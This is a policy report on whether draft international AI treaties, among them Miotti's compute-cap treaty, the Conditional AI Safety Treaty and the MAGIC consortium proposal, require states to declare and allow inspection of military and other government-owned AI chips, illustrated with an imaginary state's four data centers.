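# How Draft International AI Treaties Treat Government-Owned Data Centers and Chips

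## How a treaty can reach, or miss, chips that a government owns

Several research groups, companies and campaign organizations have drafted international treaties on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These would ban, cap or monitor the training of the most capable systems, largely through rules on AI chips (processors specialized for training or running AI models) and the data centers that house them. No state has adopted any of these drafts. They most obviously target companies, but governments also own and rent AI chips, including for their armed forces and intelligence services. A treaty's wording determines whether a party (a state that has joined the treaty and must keep its rules) has to tell anyone about those chips. In this report, "government-owned compute" means the data centers and AI chips that a state, including its military and intelligence services, owns or runs.

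### Why drafters count chips

Drafters would rather limit what AI systems can do than how much hardware went into them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it, so they use the amount of computation as a proxy. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a training run. A compute cap bans training with more than a set number of FLOP.

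Hardware is also easier to govern than software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a lot of power. Governments can deny people access to physical chips far more easily than to data, algorithms or trained models. Computing power is easy to measure and report. Finally, a small number of firms dominate key steps of production. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how such treaties could work in practice, notes that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to produce them.

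The number of chips in a data center limits how much training it can do in a given time. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about precision and utilization. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days, and one of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in their draft, takes two years. An inspector who knows that a building holds sixteen of these chips can therefore estimate the most training that could have been done there in the past month.

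According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments can be confident that no covert, dangerous development is under way if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. A defence ministry's chips count the same as a company's, so a large military stockpile that no one has to report would leave the count too incomplete to give that confidence.

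### Declaration and inspection

In a declaration, a party formally tells the other parties or an international agency what it holds and where. Verification means checking that the declaration is true and complete and that the party keeps the rules. Inspection is one way to do this.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a hypothetical agreement in which parties give an international organization the locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors pick a random sample of the identifiers that a data center supposedly holds, and the operator gives them access to those chips so they can check that each one is there. They can also count the chips in the server rooms and read some of the identifiers to see whether any chip is missing from the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)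 adds checks on the building's design to make sure that it has no hidden room with an undeclared cluster inside.

Verification starts from the list of sites that each party declares. If a party never had to declare a site, inspectors have no identifiers to sample there, and other states have to find it themselves. They might use national technical means (their own satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing) or request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. But even a successful search would only reveal a data center that the party was entitled not to declare. The scope of the declaration clause therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets.

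Outsiders can reconstruct part of the list on their own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research organization, that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Epoch AI identified facilities housing only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones. The ownership figure is a poor guide to what governments hold, because a ministry may lease chips that a company owns. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to come under control through the declarations states make when they join.

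### Five kinds of clause

A treaty can cover government-owned compute by naming it explicitly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have parties prohibit the "civilian or military" development of systems above the cap. A similarly worded declaration clause would name military and intelligence data centers.

General wording can have the same effect without mentioning military or intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues require advance reports of large training runs by "the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction". Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, firms and places, chiefly those on its own territory. A defence ministry is part of the state, so it presumably counts as "the Party". This is a strong inference, but a reader who relies on it should label it as an inference, because the clause does not mention armed forces.

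Some draft treaties keep government sites subject to inspection but change how inspectors monitor them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a more sensitive facility might get more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Article VII of a similar draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also has the verifying agency vary its approach with a site's sensitivity for national security. According to the commentary on that draft, this is meant to give inspectors the information they need without giving them access to military secrets on the chips.

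A treaty limited to civilian AI exempts military and other national-security AI from its rules, so it misses government-owned chips used for that work. Individual articles can also be limited to civilian AI even when the rest of the treaty is not. Miotti's proposed ban covers the military, but the proposal also includes a channel through which "civilian artificial intelligence developers" must share evidence of dangerous development. It places a matching duty on the state, but not on military developers.

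Finally, a draft may leave unclear whether it covers government-owned chips. Under Miotti's draft, parties undertake to self-report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the clause does not specify who owns the hardware. One can infer that army hardware counts, because the ban covers military systems and the same article provides for finding "undeclared or secret facilities", though the draft does not state this.

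Government-owned chips are not exempt just because a draft treaty does not mention them. As a general rule, Levy and Paoletta (2025) write in the *Southwestern Journal of International Law*, treaty obligations frequently extend to a party's entire territory unless the treaty shows a different intention. This rule concerns geography rather than ownership, so it cannot prove that a treaty covers a data center on an army base, but it gives no reason to exclude one either. A government with something to hide would probably still interpret the omission in its own favour, so drafters have good reason to state whether government-owned chips are covered.

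### Four data centers

Suppose that Arden, an imaginary state, joins a treaty. It has an interest in four data centers, each big enough for the treaty's rules to apply:

- the ministry site, which Arden's defence ministry owns, on an army base at home;
- the leased site, also at home, which a private company owns and leases to the defence ministry;
- the telecom site, which belongs to a state-owned telecommunications firm and serves its ordinary customers in Arden;
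- the overseas site, which Arden's science ministry runs on the soil of a neighbouring state, Belmar.

The table shows whether Arden must declare each one under five invented clauses.

| Clause | Ministry site | Leased site | Telecom site | Overseas site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named: "Each party declares every data center that it owns or runs, including military and intelligence sites, and every other data center within its jurisdiction." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
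| General: "Each party declares every data center within its jurisdiction." | Yes, by inference | Yes | Yes | No; yes with "jurisdiction or control" |
| Inspected differently: the general clause, plus "At sites that a party marks as sensitive, inspectors rely on remote measurement." | Yes, by inference | Yes | Yes | No; yes with "jurisdiction or control" |
| Civilian scope: "Each party declares every civilian data center within its jurisdiction." | No | Depends on whether "civilian" describes the owner or the user | Yes | No; yes with "jurisdiction or control" |
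| Silent: "The agency keeps a register of large data centers." | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Arden's overseas site is in Belmar and subject to Belmar's law, so on the usual territorial reading it falls under Belmar's jurisdiction, not Arden's. If Belmar has joined the treaty, it must declare the site. If Belmar hasn't joined, no one has to declare it, and Arden can run as many chips there as it likes without registering them. If the treaty adds the words "or control", Arden must declare the site, because its officials control access and decide what the chips compute. The named clause also requires Arden to declare the site, because it covers any site Arden runs, wherever it is.

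Drafters who want the wider phrase can use the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. Its declaration clause, *Article III*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), covers weapons that a state "owns or possesses" as well as those "in any place under its jurisdiction or control". It also requires the host state to report separately any weapons that another state keeps on its territory, so the two states' reports can be checked against each other.

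Disarmament treaties use the word "control" without defining it, so its meaning is unclear in some cases. A government that runs a data center abroad clearly controls it. The
 answer is less clear if Arden rents ten thousand chips by remote access from a company in Belmar, because Arden chooses the workload but the company could switch the machines off. A drafter concerned about such arrangements would have to define what counts as control.

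A clause's reach also depends on what "within its jurisdiction" describes. "Every data center within its jurisdiction" covers buildings according to where they stand. "Any entity within its jurisdiction" is about who acts, so it could reach a firm registered in Arden even when the firm's servers are in Belmar. But a lawyer for the defence ministry could argue that the ministry is the state itself, not an "entity" within the state's jurisdiction. The longer formula rules out that argument by putting "the Party" first.

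A treaty with civilian scope excludes the ministry site, as the drafters intended. Whether it covers the leased site depends on what "civilian" describes. If it describes the owner, Arden must declare a data center full of military work. If it describes the user, the company's chips leave the register on the day the lease begins, and a government could keep more chips out of the treaty by signing more leases. The telecom site is covered either way, because state ownership does not make a firm military. A treaty limited to *private companies* would exclude the telecom site, but it would cover the leased site if it classified sites by ownership.

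Under the silent clause, the territorial rule supports including the three sites at home but is less helpful for the one in Belmar. These are inferences from a general rule, and the clause also leaves unclear who must report to the agency.

### Regulating developers is a different duty

Many treaty clauses require a state to regulate AI developers, and these are easy to mistake for clauses that require the state to report its own chips. Miotti contains both kinds. Parties agree to regulate systems below the cap but above a lower threshold by requiring "any entity" that develops or uses them to show that it follows suitable safeguards. In a later article, they accept responsibility for regulating developers whose work under their jurisdiction could threaten national or global security. A separate article commits parties to report their own hardware.

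The practical difference is who gets information about the chips. Suppose that Arden's treaty contains only the duty to regulate. Arden passes a licensing law, the telecom firm applies for a licence, and Arden's regulator reviews the firm's safeguards. Belmar and the other parties have no right to see the file. If the defence ministry counts as "any entity", it also needs a licence, but another office of its own government issues it. If Arden's parliament exempts the ministry from the law, the other parties can complain that "any entity" meant everyone, and Arden can answer that the clause was meant for industry. Neither side could cite a count of Arden's chips, because the treaty never required Arden to provide one.

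If a treaty requires a state to declare its chips, the state itself owes that information to outsiders. It must ask its own defence ministry what the ministry holds, report the answer in writing and take responsibility for it. If the answer is false, the state has breached the treaty, whereas under a licensing law the fault might lie with a company that the regulator failed to catch.

A ban can have the same gap if a state promises only to forbid others from training above a cap, because it has not explicitly promised to refrain itself. Scher and colleagues close the gap by having each party agree both "to not conduct" such training and "to not permit" it by any entity within its jurisdiction. Baker lists the need to restrict governments as well as businesses among the challenges that AI treaties would plausibly share with nuclear arms control. With AI chips, governments and businesses are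 harder to separate than the word "developer" suggests, since at the leased site the company owns the hardware but the ministry is the developer.

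## Treaties that cap training compute

Three proposed treaties center on a limit on training compute. Tolga Bilge published a blueprint for the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) in 2023. Miotti's compute-cap treaty followed that November and took principles from TAISC, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Existential Risk Observatory first proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a 2024 magazine article. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) set out its provisions after reviewing earlier proposals, including TAISC and Miotti's.

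### The numbers

Miotti's treaty bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP (the "Moratorium Threshold") and regulates those above 10^21 FLOP (the "Danger Threshold"). Scholefield and colleagues' comparison of proposals lists the regulatory threshold, 10^21, as Miotti's figure, which makes the treaty look like the strictest of the group even though its ban starts a thousand times higher.

Under TAISC, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty doesn't specify a compute threshold. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it. A developer that crossed it would face audits, and would have to stop only if the institutes judged the risk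 unacceptable.

The table converts these numbers into training time for a hypothetical military cluster of 1,000 H100s, using the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

| Threshold | FLOP | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti: regulation begins | 10^21 | 17 minutes |
| TAISC: only the joint laboratory may continue | 10^23 | 28 hours |
| Miotti: ban begins | 10^24 | 12 days |
| TAISC: nobody may continue | 2.5 × 10^25 | 9.5 months |

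These times depend on how one counts an operation. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers mostly train large models with 16-bit or smaller numbers, which chips process much faster. Read literally, the definition excludes those operations. A defence ministry or a company could exploit that, so the definition needs fixing regardless of who owns the chips.

Parties to Miotti's treaty also undertake to prohibit the deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the training cap. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and all such models are at least ten times over Miotti's cap. An army that ran a commercial model of that size for its staff officers, without training any models itself, would be using a system that its government had promised to prohibit.

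The cap should also fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less computation. Parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. The treaty has no provision for models trained lawfully before a reduction, so a model that a ministry already holds might become illegal. Counting the ministry's chips would not help other parties discover this, because a trained model is a file that fits on a few storage drives.

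### Whether the ban binds the state's own projects

Article II of Miotti's draft treaty explicitly covers the military in both the compute ban and a separate ban on human-level AI and superintelligence "for civilian or military purposes". The separate ban has no compute threshold, so it would apply to a ministry that built such a system with less than 10^24 FLOP.

Each party "undertakes to prohibit" these systems, which is a weaker commitment than in Miotti's own summary of the article, where the parties "agree not to develop" them. The difference probably doesn't matter much for military systems, because armed forces belong to the state and a government can hardly claim to have prohibited military development while paying for it. It could matter for a science ministry or a national laboratory. In some legal systems a statute does not bind the government unless it explicitly provides for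 that, so a state could pass the required ban and leave its own civilian researchers outside it. Other parties would have a good argument that this defeats the purpose of the treaty, but the article's wording alone would not settle the question. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's outline of the draft by Scher and colleagues, describes a first article that avoids this problem by binding the state as well.

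Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, Miotti's text requires "any entity" to show safeguards, such as third-party audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. The phrase is very broad and is better read as including a defence ministry. A ministry could still argue that it is exempt, because the paragraphs on either side of this range, which are in effect outright bans, mention the military and this one does not.

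The compute thresholds in TAISC, as Scholefield and colleagues report them, suggest that the treaty restricts governments as well as companies. According to their review, only the joint laboratory may develop models above 10^23 FLOP, which would exclude national ministries, and nobody may develop models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The review does not report whether TAISC names military use, and the treaty could contain a national-security clause that a short description omits.

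The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the most direct wording on who develops the model. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that it "ideally apply" to both public-sector and private models, whether civilian or military, and Barten's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), a forum post announcing the paper, recommends the same. This wording names public-sector developers explicitly, whereas readers of Miotti's text must infer them from the word "military". However, it is a policy paper's recommendation that has not yet been drafted as a treaty article, and "ideally" allows for a narrower scope. Scholefield and colleagues add that the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective. If either refused to join unless its armed forces were exempt, negotiators would have to choose between including that country and covering its military, and Scholefield and colleagues don't say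 which matters more.

The review of earlier proposals doesn't help much with that choice either. It compares them by threshold, what developers must prove, legal form and verification method, but not by whether they cover state or military projects. It discusses at some length a proposal with "civilian AI" in its title, but doesn't treat that limit as a difference from the others. Most of its language assumes that developers are companies, with products, commercial conflicts of interest and cloud providers. A reader could conclude that the proposals agree on scope, but the review doesn't examine whether they do.

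### What a state must report about its own chips

Of the three texts, only Miotti's clearly requires states to report hardware themselves. Its Article V applies this duty to "large concentrations of advanced hardware", which by inference includes army data centers.

The treaty's weak point is that it does not define "large". "Advanced hardware" means chips that could be used to build a system above the Danger Threshold. A single H100 could do that in about twelve days, so the definition covers practically every AI chip, and what a state has to report depends on the size of a "concentration". If parties set the reporting minimum at 10,000 H100s, a ministry could keep 1,000 at an unreported site and break the training cap in twelve days. To catch every site that could break the cap within a year, they would have to set the minimum at about 32. MIRI's draft sets its minimum at 16 H100-equivalents.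 It also provides for monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP and any training above 10^24 FLOP.

A low reporting threshold creates work, because 32 H100s fit in four ordinary servers, which a military could keep in many places. But under a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP, counting only giant data centers isn't really an option. Drafters could raise the cap, accept that small sites will go unreported, or ask governments for a very detailed inventory.

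Article V also does not specify who receives the report. States would send it to "relevant international authorities", but the agency that would presumably collect it would not exist when the treaty takes effect. Article VI only commits the parties to negotiate in good faith to create one. Because the treaty enters into force 60 days after a second state ratifies it, two governments could for a time owe each other information and have no common office to send it to. Article V sets no date for the first report, no interval for later ones and no duty to report what the chips are doing.

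These gaps remain in the current version. Miotti revised the paper in September 2025, but Articles II, V and IX (the cap, the reporting duty and the arms-race clause) are unchanged from the earlier text that Miotti's co-author posted online. That post invited others to strengthen the treaty and "describe compute limitations in more detail", so the drafters evidently did not consider the wording final.

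*What exactly would an international AI treaty say?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that unclear technical terms are no obstacle to starting negotiations, and that existing drafts will not dictate what a real treaty contains. This seems right about starting negotiations, but it is less reassuring about military compute, because two governments can agree to a phrase like "large concentrations" while each privately assumes a number that suits its own defence ministry.

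The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require cloud compute providers to report their customers' compute consumption to a designated authority "to the best of their ability". Of Arden's four data centers, the leased site fits this rule best, because a private company supplies the defence ministry there and would have to report it as a customer. At the ministry site, the ministry owns the chips and uses them itself, so nobody has to report under this clause, even though the treaty is meant to cover military models. The paper leaves open whether the designated authority would be a national one. If it were, Belmar might not see the report on the leased site either.

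Other provisions would reveal some of the ministry's chips. Chip sellers and buyers would report transactions, and authorities would track shipments through customs and financial records. If the ministry openly bought 5,000 chips after the treaty began, the purchase would appear in these records. New sales records would not cover chips the ministry already owned. A one-time declaration of existing stock would cover those chips, but Scholefield and colleagues do not recommend one.

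Their description of TAISC includes an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission but no reporting clause, which is only weak evidence about what the blueprint itself requires. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty*, a proposal with similar parts, calls for compute thresholds on "any given AI model", a joint safety laboratory and a commission to monitor compliance. That wording would presumably cover a ministry's model. But the letter's core components do not require states to report their chips, and without such reports a commission would first have to look for the hardware.

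### Who would inspect a ministry

Miotti's treaty gives no one a right to inspect when it enters into force. Parties recognize the need for a protocol "allowing for investigation by independent evaluators within their borders" and undertake to negotiate one. Under that protocol, the planned agency would verify that states keep their obligations. Until the parties agree on it, a state can refuse all inspections of its military data centers without breaking the treaty, as long as it keeps negotiating in good faith.

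The phrase "within their borders" also makes it harder to investigate chips that a government keeps abroad. The reporting duty has no territorial limit, so Arden should arguably report the data center it runs in Belmar. But the promise to negotiate about investigations covers only each party's own territory, so Belmar would have to decide whether to let evaluators in. Belmar may be reluctant to offend Arden, its ally, or may not have joined the treaty.

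The treaty offers other ways to raise a suspicion, though none was clearly designed for suspicions about a government. Parties must tell the United Nations Security Council when they suspect "an individual or group" of developing highly dangerous systems. That wording fits a company or a criminal gang better than a government, and the United States and China, as permanent members, could veto enforcement action against their own military projects. Parties must also report suspected noncompliance more generally, and an international hotline would connect their leaders. If two states disagree about what the treaty requires, they consult and then seek a settlement by peaceful means of their choice.

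Whistleblowers may be the most promising way to uncover a secret program. The treaty defines a whistleblower as someone who reports "unlawful or dangerous" development to the state where it happens or to a trusted international agency. Because the definition includes dangerous development, an engineer at the ministry site could qualify by reporting the classified project to the international agency, even if the project is lawful in Arden. But the engineer would have to rely for protection on Arden, the government running the project, and states often punish the disclosure of military secrets severely.

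The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies instead on AI safety institutes or other public bodies to examine models during development. They would have "grey or white box" access, meaning they could study at least some of a model's inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private bodies could audit the developer's security and management. This raises the question of whose institute would examine a military model.

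Scholefield and colleagues cite a possible answer from Ziosi and colleagues, who explain that an institute may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, because of the access and security clearance required. The institutes would then have to recognize one another's results. This seems workable for a company's model, since the public institute and the private developer have different interests. But for a defence ministry's model, one part of Arden's government would test another, and Belmar would accept the result. Scholefield and colleagues recommend third-party evaluators because developers have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own products. The same objection applies to a government that evaluates itself, although they don't make that point.

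Outside inspections could correct for this. The treaty's recommended methods include routine and challenge inspections, and Scholefield and colleagues think an international institution might usefully conduct them, to reduce suspicion between states and the risk of conflict. However, they are cautious about whether inspections can work, ranking them as less feasible than remote sensing or customs and financial intelligence, and more feasible only than monitoring devices built into the hardware. They do not specify whether inspectors could enter a military base.

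### The pledge against an arms race

Article IX of Miotti's treaty, which looks like the clause most likely to limit military compute, commits the parties only to negotiate in good faith on "effective measures" to end an AI arms race and prevent future ones. The paper's abstract describes this more strongly, as "a commitment to avoid an AI arms race". The article's wording closely follows Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear powers promised in Article VI to negotiate an end to their own arms race, but they still have nuclear arsenals more than fifty years after that treaty entered into force.

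The clause does not limit how many chips an army may own. Arden could double the ministry site every year and still comply with the treaty, as long as it kept each training run below 10^24 FLOP and sent diplomats to the talks. It could use the extra chips to run thousands of copies of permitted models for targeting, code-breaking or logistics, because the cap limits the size of a system, not the number of copies a state runs. Other parties might call this an arms race, but the treaty does not define the term.

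Article IX anticipates future limits on military competition, which suggests that the drafters meant the treaty to cover the armed forces. It therefore supports including army hardware in the reporting duty. It might also give the parties a forum for negotiating a ceiling on total military compute later. Until they agree on one, military compute is subject to the training cap and the duty to report large concentrations, but the treaty does not limit its total.

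### Why a ministry gets no exemption

Judging by the Miotti treaty and Scholefield and colleagues' paper, none of the three proposals comes with a separate argument for covering government projects, so the reason has to come from the general case for the treaty. In the preamble, Miotti traces the danger to uncontrolled AI systems and human misuse, and the parties affirm that nobody should create human-level AI until the international community is confident it can control it. Scholefield and colleagues cite the same two causes and add that harm from AI would cross national borders.

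These two causes lead to different conclusions about a defence ministry. If misuse were the only concern, a government could coherently ask for an exemption, because states already let their soldiers carry weapons that they forbid to everyone else, and most governments consider their own use of force legitimate. Their rivals would disagree, but only about who may hold a dangerous tool. This case for an exemption doesn't apply to loss of control. If nobody knows how to keep a system of a certain size under control, the military doesn't either, and a system that escapes from an army base is no safer than one that escapes from a private company.

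A ministry may well have better security than a company, but guards and classified networks mostly protect a model from thieves. The information-security rules in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review are likewise meant to stop attackers from stealing a model or stripping out its safety features. Tight isolation could also make it harder for a system to escape, but that would be an argument for letting any developer with equally tight isolation go ahead, not just ministries.

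Arden's generals can make a more serious strategic argument, that Belmar will cheat and Arden needs its own program in case it does. But fear of a rival is one of the main reasons to have a treaty. Scholefield and colleagues warn that without international collaboration, competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. Exempting defence ministries would let that competition continue in the institutions most directly responsible for it.

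The argument from loss of control supports a cap without exceptions for the state, and Scholefield and colleagues apply it to an international laboratory as well, for which they propose no exemption. But accepting that argument doesn't let anyone verify that the ministry is complying. The generals' fear that Belmar will cheat is reasonable if Belmar never has to declare its military chips, and each side's fear then gives the other a reason to hedge. An unverified cap may favour the less honest government, since the honest one stops at 10^24 FLOP while its rival can pass that limit in twelve days on 1,000 hidden chips. Miotti's reporting clause, though vague, therefore does more to make the military ban credible than a stronger statement of the ban would.

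The Conditional AI Safety Treaty makes the problem harder in one respect, because a conditional pause depends on a judgement about whether a particular model is too dangerous, while a fixed cap depends only on the size of a training run. The Existential Risk Observatory chose the condition for political reasons. According to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, many people find an immediate global pause politically unpalatable, because human-level AI may still be a long way off and the technology can do a lot of good in the meantime. But the judgement rests on tests that the treaty's proposers call an immature science, and they quote the UK's institute as saying that such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. With a secret military model, Belmar would have to trust an uncertain test carried out by an interested party on a system it may never see.

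A reader commenting on Barten's post asked whether powerful states would accept any of this. The reader said that dominant countries have resisted giving up their advantages in other fields, as large economies did over carbon emissions, and that the United States had recently seemed less willing to bind itself on AI. The reader suggested that regional groups such as the European Union and the African Union might influence the leading powers. The reply called this approach interesting but did not address the problem of resistance from powerful states. That resistance is likely to be strongest for military compute, where a state would be giving up an advantage and also revealing to its rivals how large that advantage had been.

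## Compute caps that exempt one international laboratory

A government may find it easier to give up its own advanced AI program if it gets a share in a joint one. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed such an exchange a month before Miotti's compute-cap treaty appeared. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Signatory states would ban training above a cap everywhere except inside MAGIC, a consortium they would jointly support. The suggested cap is 10^24 FLOP, the same as in the treaty. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) recommends both the consortium and the cap to governments, and its September 2025 version still does.

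### What happens to a member's own chips

The MAGIC proposal would make advanced AI development outside the consortium illegal, with no exception for ministries or armies. The cap on private compute therefore presumably applies to government-owned compute too. Arden would keep its chips, since members don't have to hand over hardware, and it could still train and run models below the cap, as under Miotti's treaty.

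The enforcement plan would work much better for companies than for ministries. Members would order cloud providers, which rent out computing power remotely, to block training runs above the cap in their jurisdictions. Hausenloy and colleagues think this needs no new domestic monitoring, because almost all AI companies work with a cloud provider and the providers already track the size of training runs. But Arden's ministry site has no provider, so the defence ministry would have to block its own runs. At the leased site, Arden could order the hardware's owner to block them, but a company that leases out a whole data center may not see what its tenant computes.

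Other members would therefore have to detect any violation by the ministry. The proposal makes signatories responsible for "mutual verification" and compares this with plans for an international agency that inspects hardware. It does not specify which data centers a member must open to others, or whether the member must first list them. In the longer term, members would build a "chip directory" and restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stay out or break the rules. Export controls would hurt a state that still needs to import chips, but a ministry with a large stockpile could continue without imports for years.

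The Manhattan Project is the only military program that the proposal discusses. Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as evidence that a laboratory can keep secrets, since the United States hid the project's nature for four years while up to 130,000 people worked on it. But the example also counts against their plan, because a hidden government program is what MAGIC's members would most need to detect.

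Like the treaty, the plans for MAGIC add a lower threshold at which regulation begins. In the MAGIC proposal, the state where the run takes place regulates it through closer monitoring, reporting and audits. In Miotti's policy paper, MAGIC either certifies the national regulators or regulates developers itself, which would give Belmar at least an indirect say in how strict Arden's regulator is. However, the paper describes the regulated developers as companies. It also proposes a national database of "all AI development" above a certain size. Read literally, that would include the defence ministry's work, but the database would belong to Arden's own government.

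In some versions of MAGIC, outside users could train or run models remotely on a central "compute bank", whose operators would monitor the users' activity. A ministry without enough chips of its own could use it, but military users would probably prefer to keep their own hardware because few defence ministries would want an international body to watch their workloads.

### Who owns and guards the laboratory

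Hausenloy and colleagues describe the laboratory's security in much more detail than its ownership, and they do not settle who would own the chips or employ the guards. The laboratory's computers would be cut off from the internet and protected by biometric locks and security patrols. Staff would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and non-compete clauses would keep them from similar projects after they left.

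The proposal suggests a neutral location such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. A neutral host helps, but it would still control the police and power grid around the site, and a stronger state could try to seize the laboratory. Whoever succeeded would gain a much larger lead than they could by seizing one laboratory today, because every other advanced program would have closed. The proposal also allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, but acknowledges that this would make security and control harder. If one of these laboratories were in Arden and the treaty collapsed, Arden would have a head start on every country without one.

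*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence*, a later proposal, treats this concentration of power as a central problem. An international organization would gather most frontier compute into a small number of secure facilities and could cut off access to the chips and models there. This goes further than MAGIC because it pools hardware. States would keep ways to stop the organization, ranging from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. If "most frontier compute" includes military chips, Arden might have to move the ministry site's best hardware into a shared facility. If it doesn't, the ministry's chips could make up much of the compute outside those facilities.

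### A twenty-year plan and its licences

*A Narrow Path*, published by the campaign group ControlAI in 2024 with Miotti as lead author (Wood, 2024), makes the international laboratory part of a longer plan. In the first phase, countries adopt laws and policies meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. They then set up international institutions, including a safety commission and a laboratory called GUARD, to keep those controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry. The plan turns to the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control only in the last phase.

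One reader of the plan's announcement on LessWrong saw it as a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with a ban on competitors and more attention to international stability. This description is close to MAGIC. The reader also suggested that GUARD could sell stock and subscriptions to make the plan more attractive to industry. Private shareholders would then own part of a laboratory with no competitors, which would be hard to reconcile with joint control by states.

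The plan's summary addresses governments more explicitly than the MAGIC proposal does. It warns of rogue development by "state and non-state actors", so it is clearly meant to prevent a secret army program, among other things. But the summary does not require ministries to report their chips. It also doesn't specify whether GUARD would take over existing government data centers or build its own, so it is unclear whether national government compute would be pooled.

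A separate brief on national regulation, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, contains specific thresholds. It shares the plan's ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems, and it proposes three licences:

- a training licence for developers of models above 10^25 FLOP;
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centers that operate above 10^17 FLOP per second;
- an application licence for developers who build on a licensed model.

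Sites with about 100 H100s or more would need a compute licence. A site with 100 would take just over three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the regulator would know about it long before it could finish a run that needs a training licence. The regulator would have much less warning under the MAGIC proposal, because the same site could exceed its 10^24 FLOP cap in under four months. A ministry with 99 H100s could exceed that cap almost as fast without needing a compute licence.

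It is unclear whether a ministry with more chips would need a compute licence either. ControlAI describes the regulator's job as making companies comply, and a licensee would have to check who its customers are, which makes little sense for a ministry that has none. But the licence covers "data centres" without specifying an owner, and the ministry site is one. The brief was probably written with companies in mind and does not settle whether state bodies need a licence. Arden's telecom site would need one on either reading because it sells computing to ordinary customers.

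Even if the licences bound the ministry, enforcement would be awkward. The regulator could withdraw a licence, delete an AI system or seek a criminal prosecution. ControlAI wants the regulator to be independent, but it would need strong support from courts and ministers if it tried to delete a defence ministry's model. The brief is also a proposal for national law, so Belmar could not use it to learn how many chips Arden's army has.

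### Why the exemption is international

The main reason to have one joint laboratory rather than one per government is to end competition. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer AI designs to be slower to develop or less capable, so unsafe designs would win a race. Separate exempt laboratories in Arden and Belmar would keep that race going. A single laboratory could take its time, provided nobody was secretly breaking the cap. *A Narrow Path* likewise calls for states to coordinate their response, because it considers a unilaterally imposed response dangerous.

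A joint laboratory would also be easier to supervise. Hausenloy and colleagues think testing a model after training is too late, because its abilities could improve rapidly during training. Overseers would have to watch the whole process and be able to stop it. The proposal cites an estimate that probably about 30 actors could gather enough chips to train a leading model. Constantly supervising one site is more realistic than supervising 30, especially if some of them are military.

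Membership is also meant to appeal to smaller states, which would gain some influence over advanced AI and a share of its benefits. The ban would work better as more of them joined. But members would not automatically get access to the research. MAGIC would select its scientists strictly and vet results before sharing them, even with researchers from signatory states. Arden could therefore shut down its own program and still learn little about MAGIC's, which its generals would surely see as a disadvantage.

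*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores an alternative in which the United States and its allies carry out frontier training together. States without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. Allies might agree on this sooner than the whole world would agree on MAGIC. But a rival outside the alliance would still have the same reason to race, because the exempt laboratory would belong to the other side.

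### The objection that the builder makes no difference

In the LessWrong discussion of Miotti's treaty, a commenter pointed out that the text contains no exemption for MAGIC and argued that adding one would be a very bad idea, because a system that escapes human control is equally dangerous whether a company, the US military or an international organization built it, however much security surrounded it. The same argument rules out an exemption for a defence ministry.

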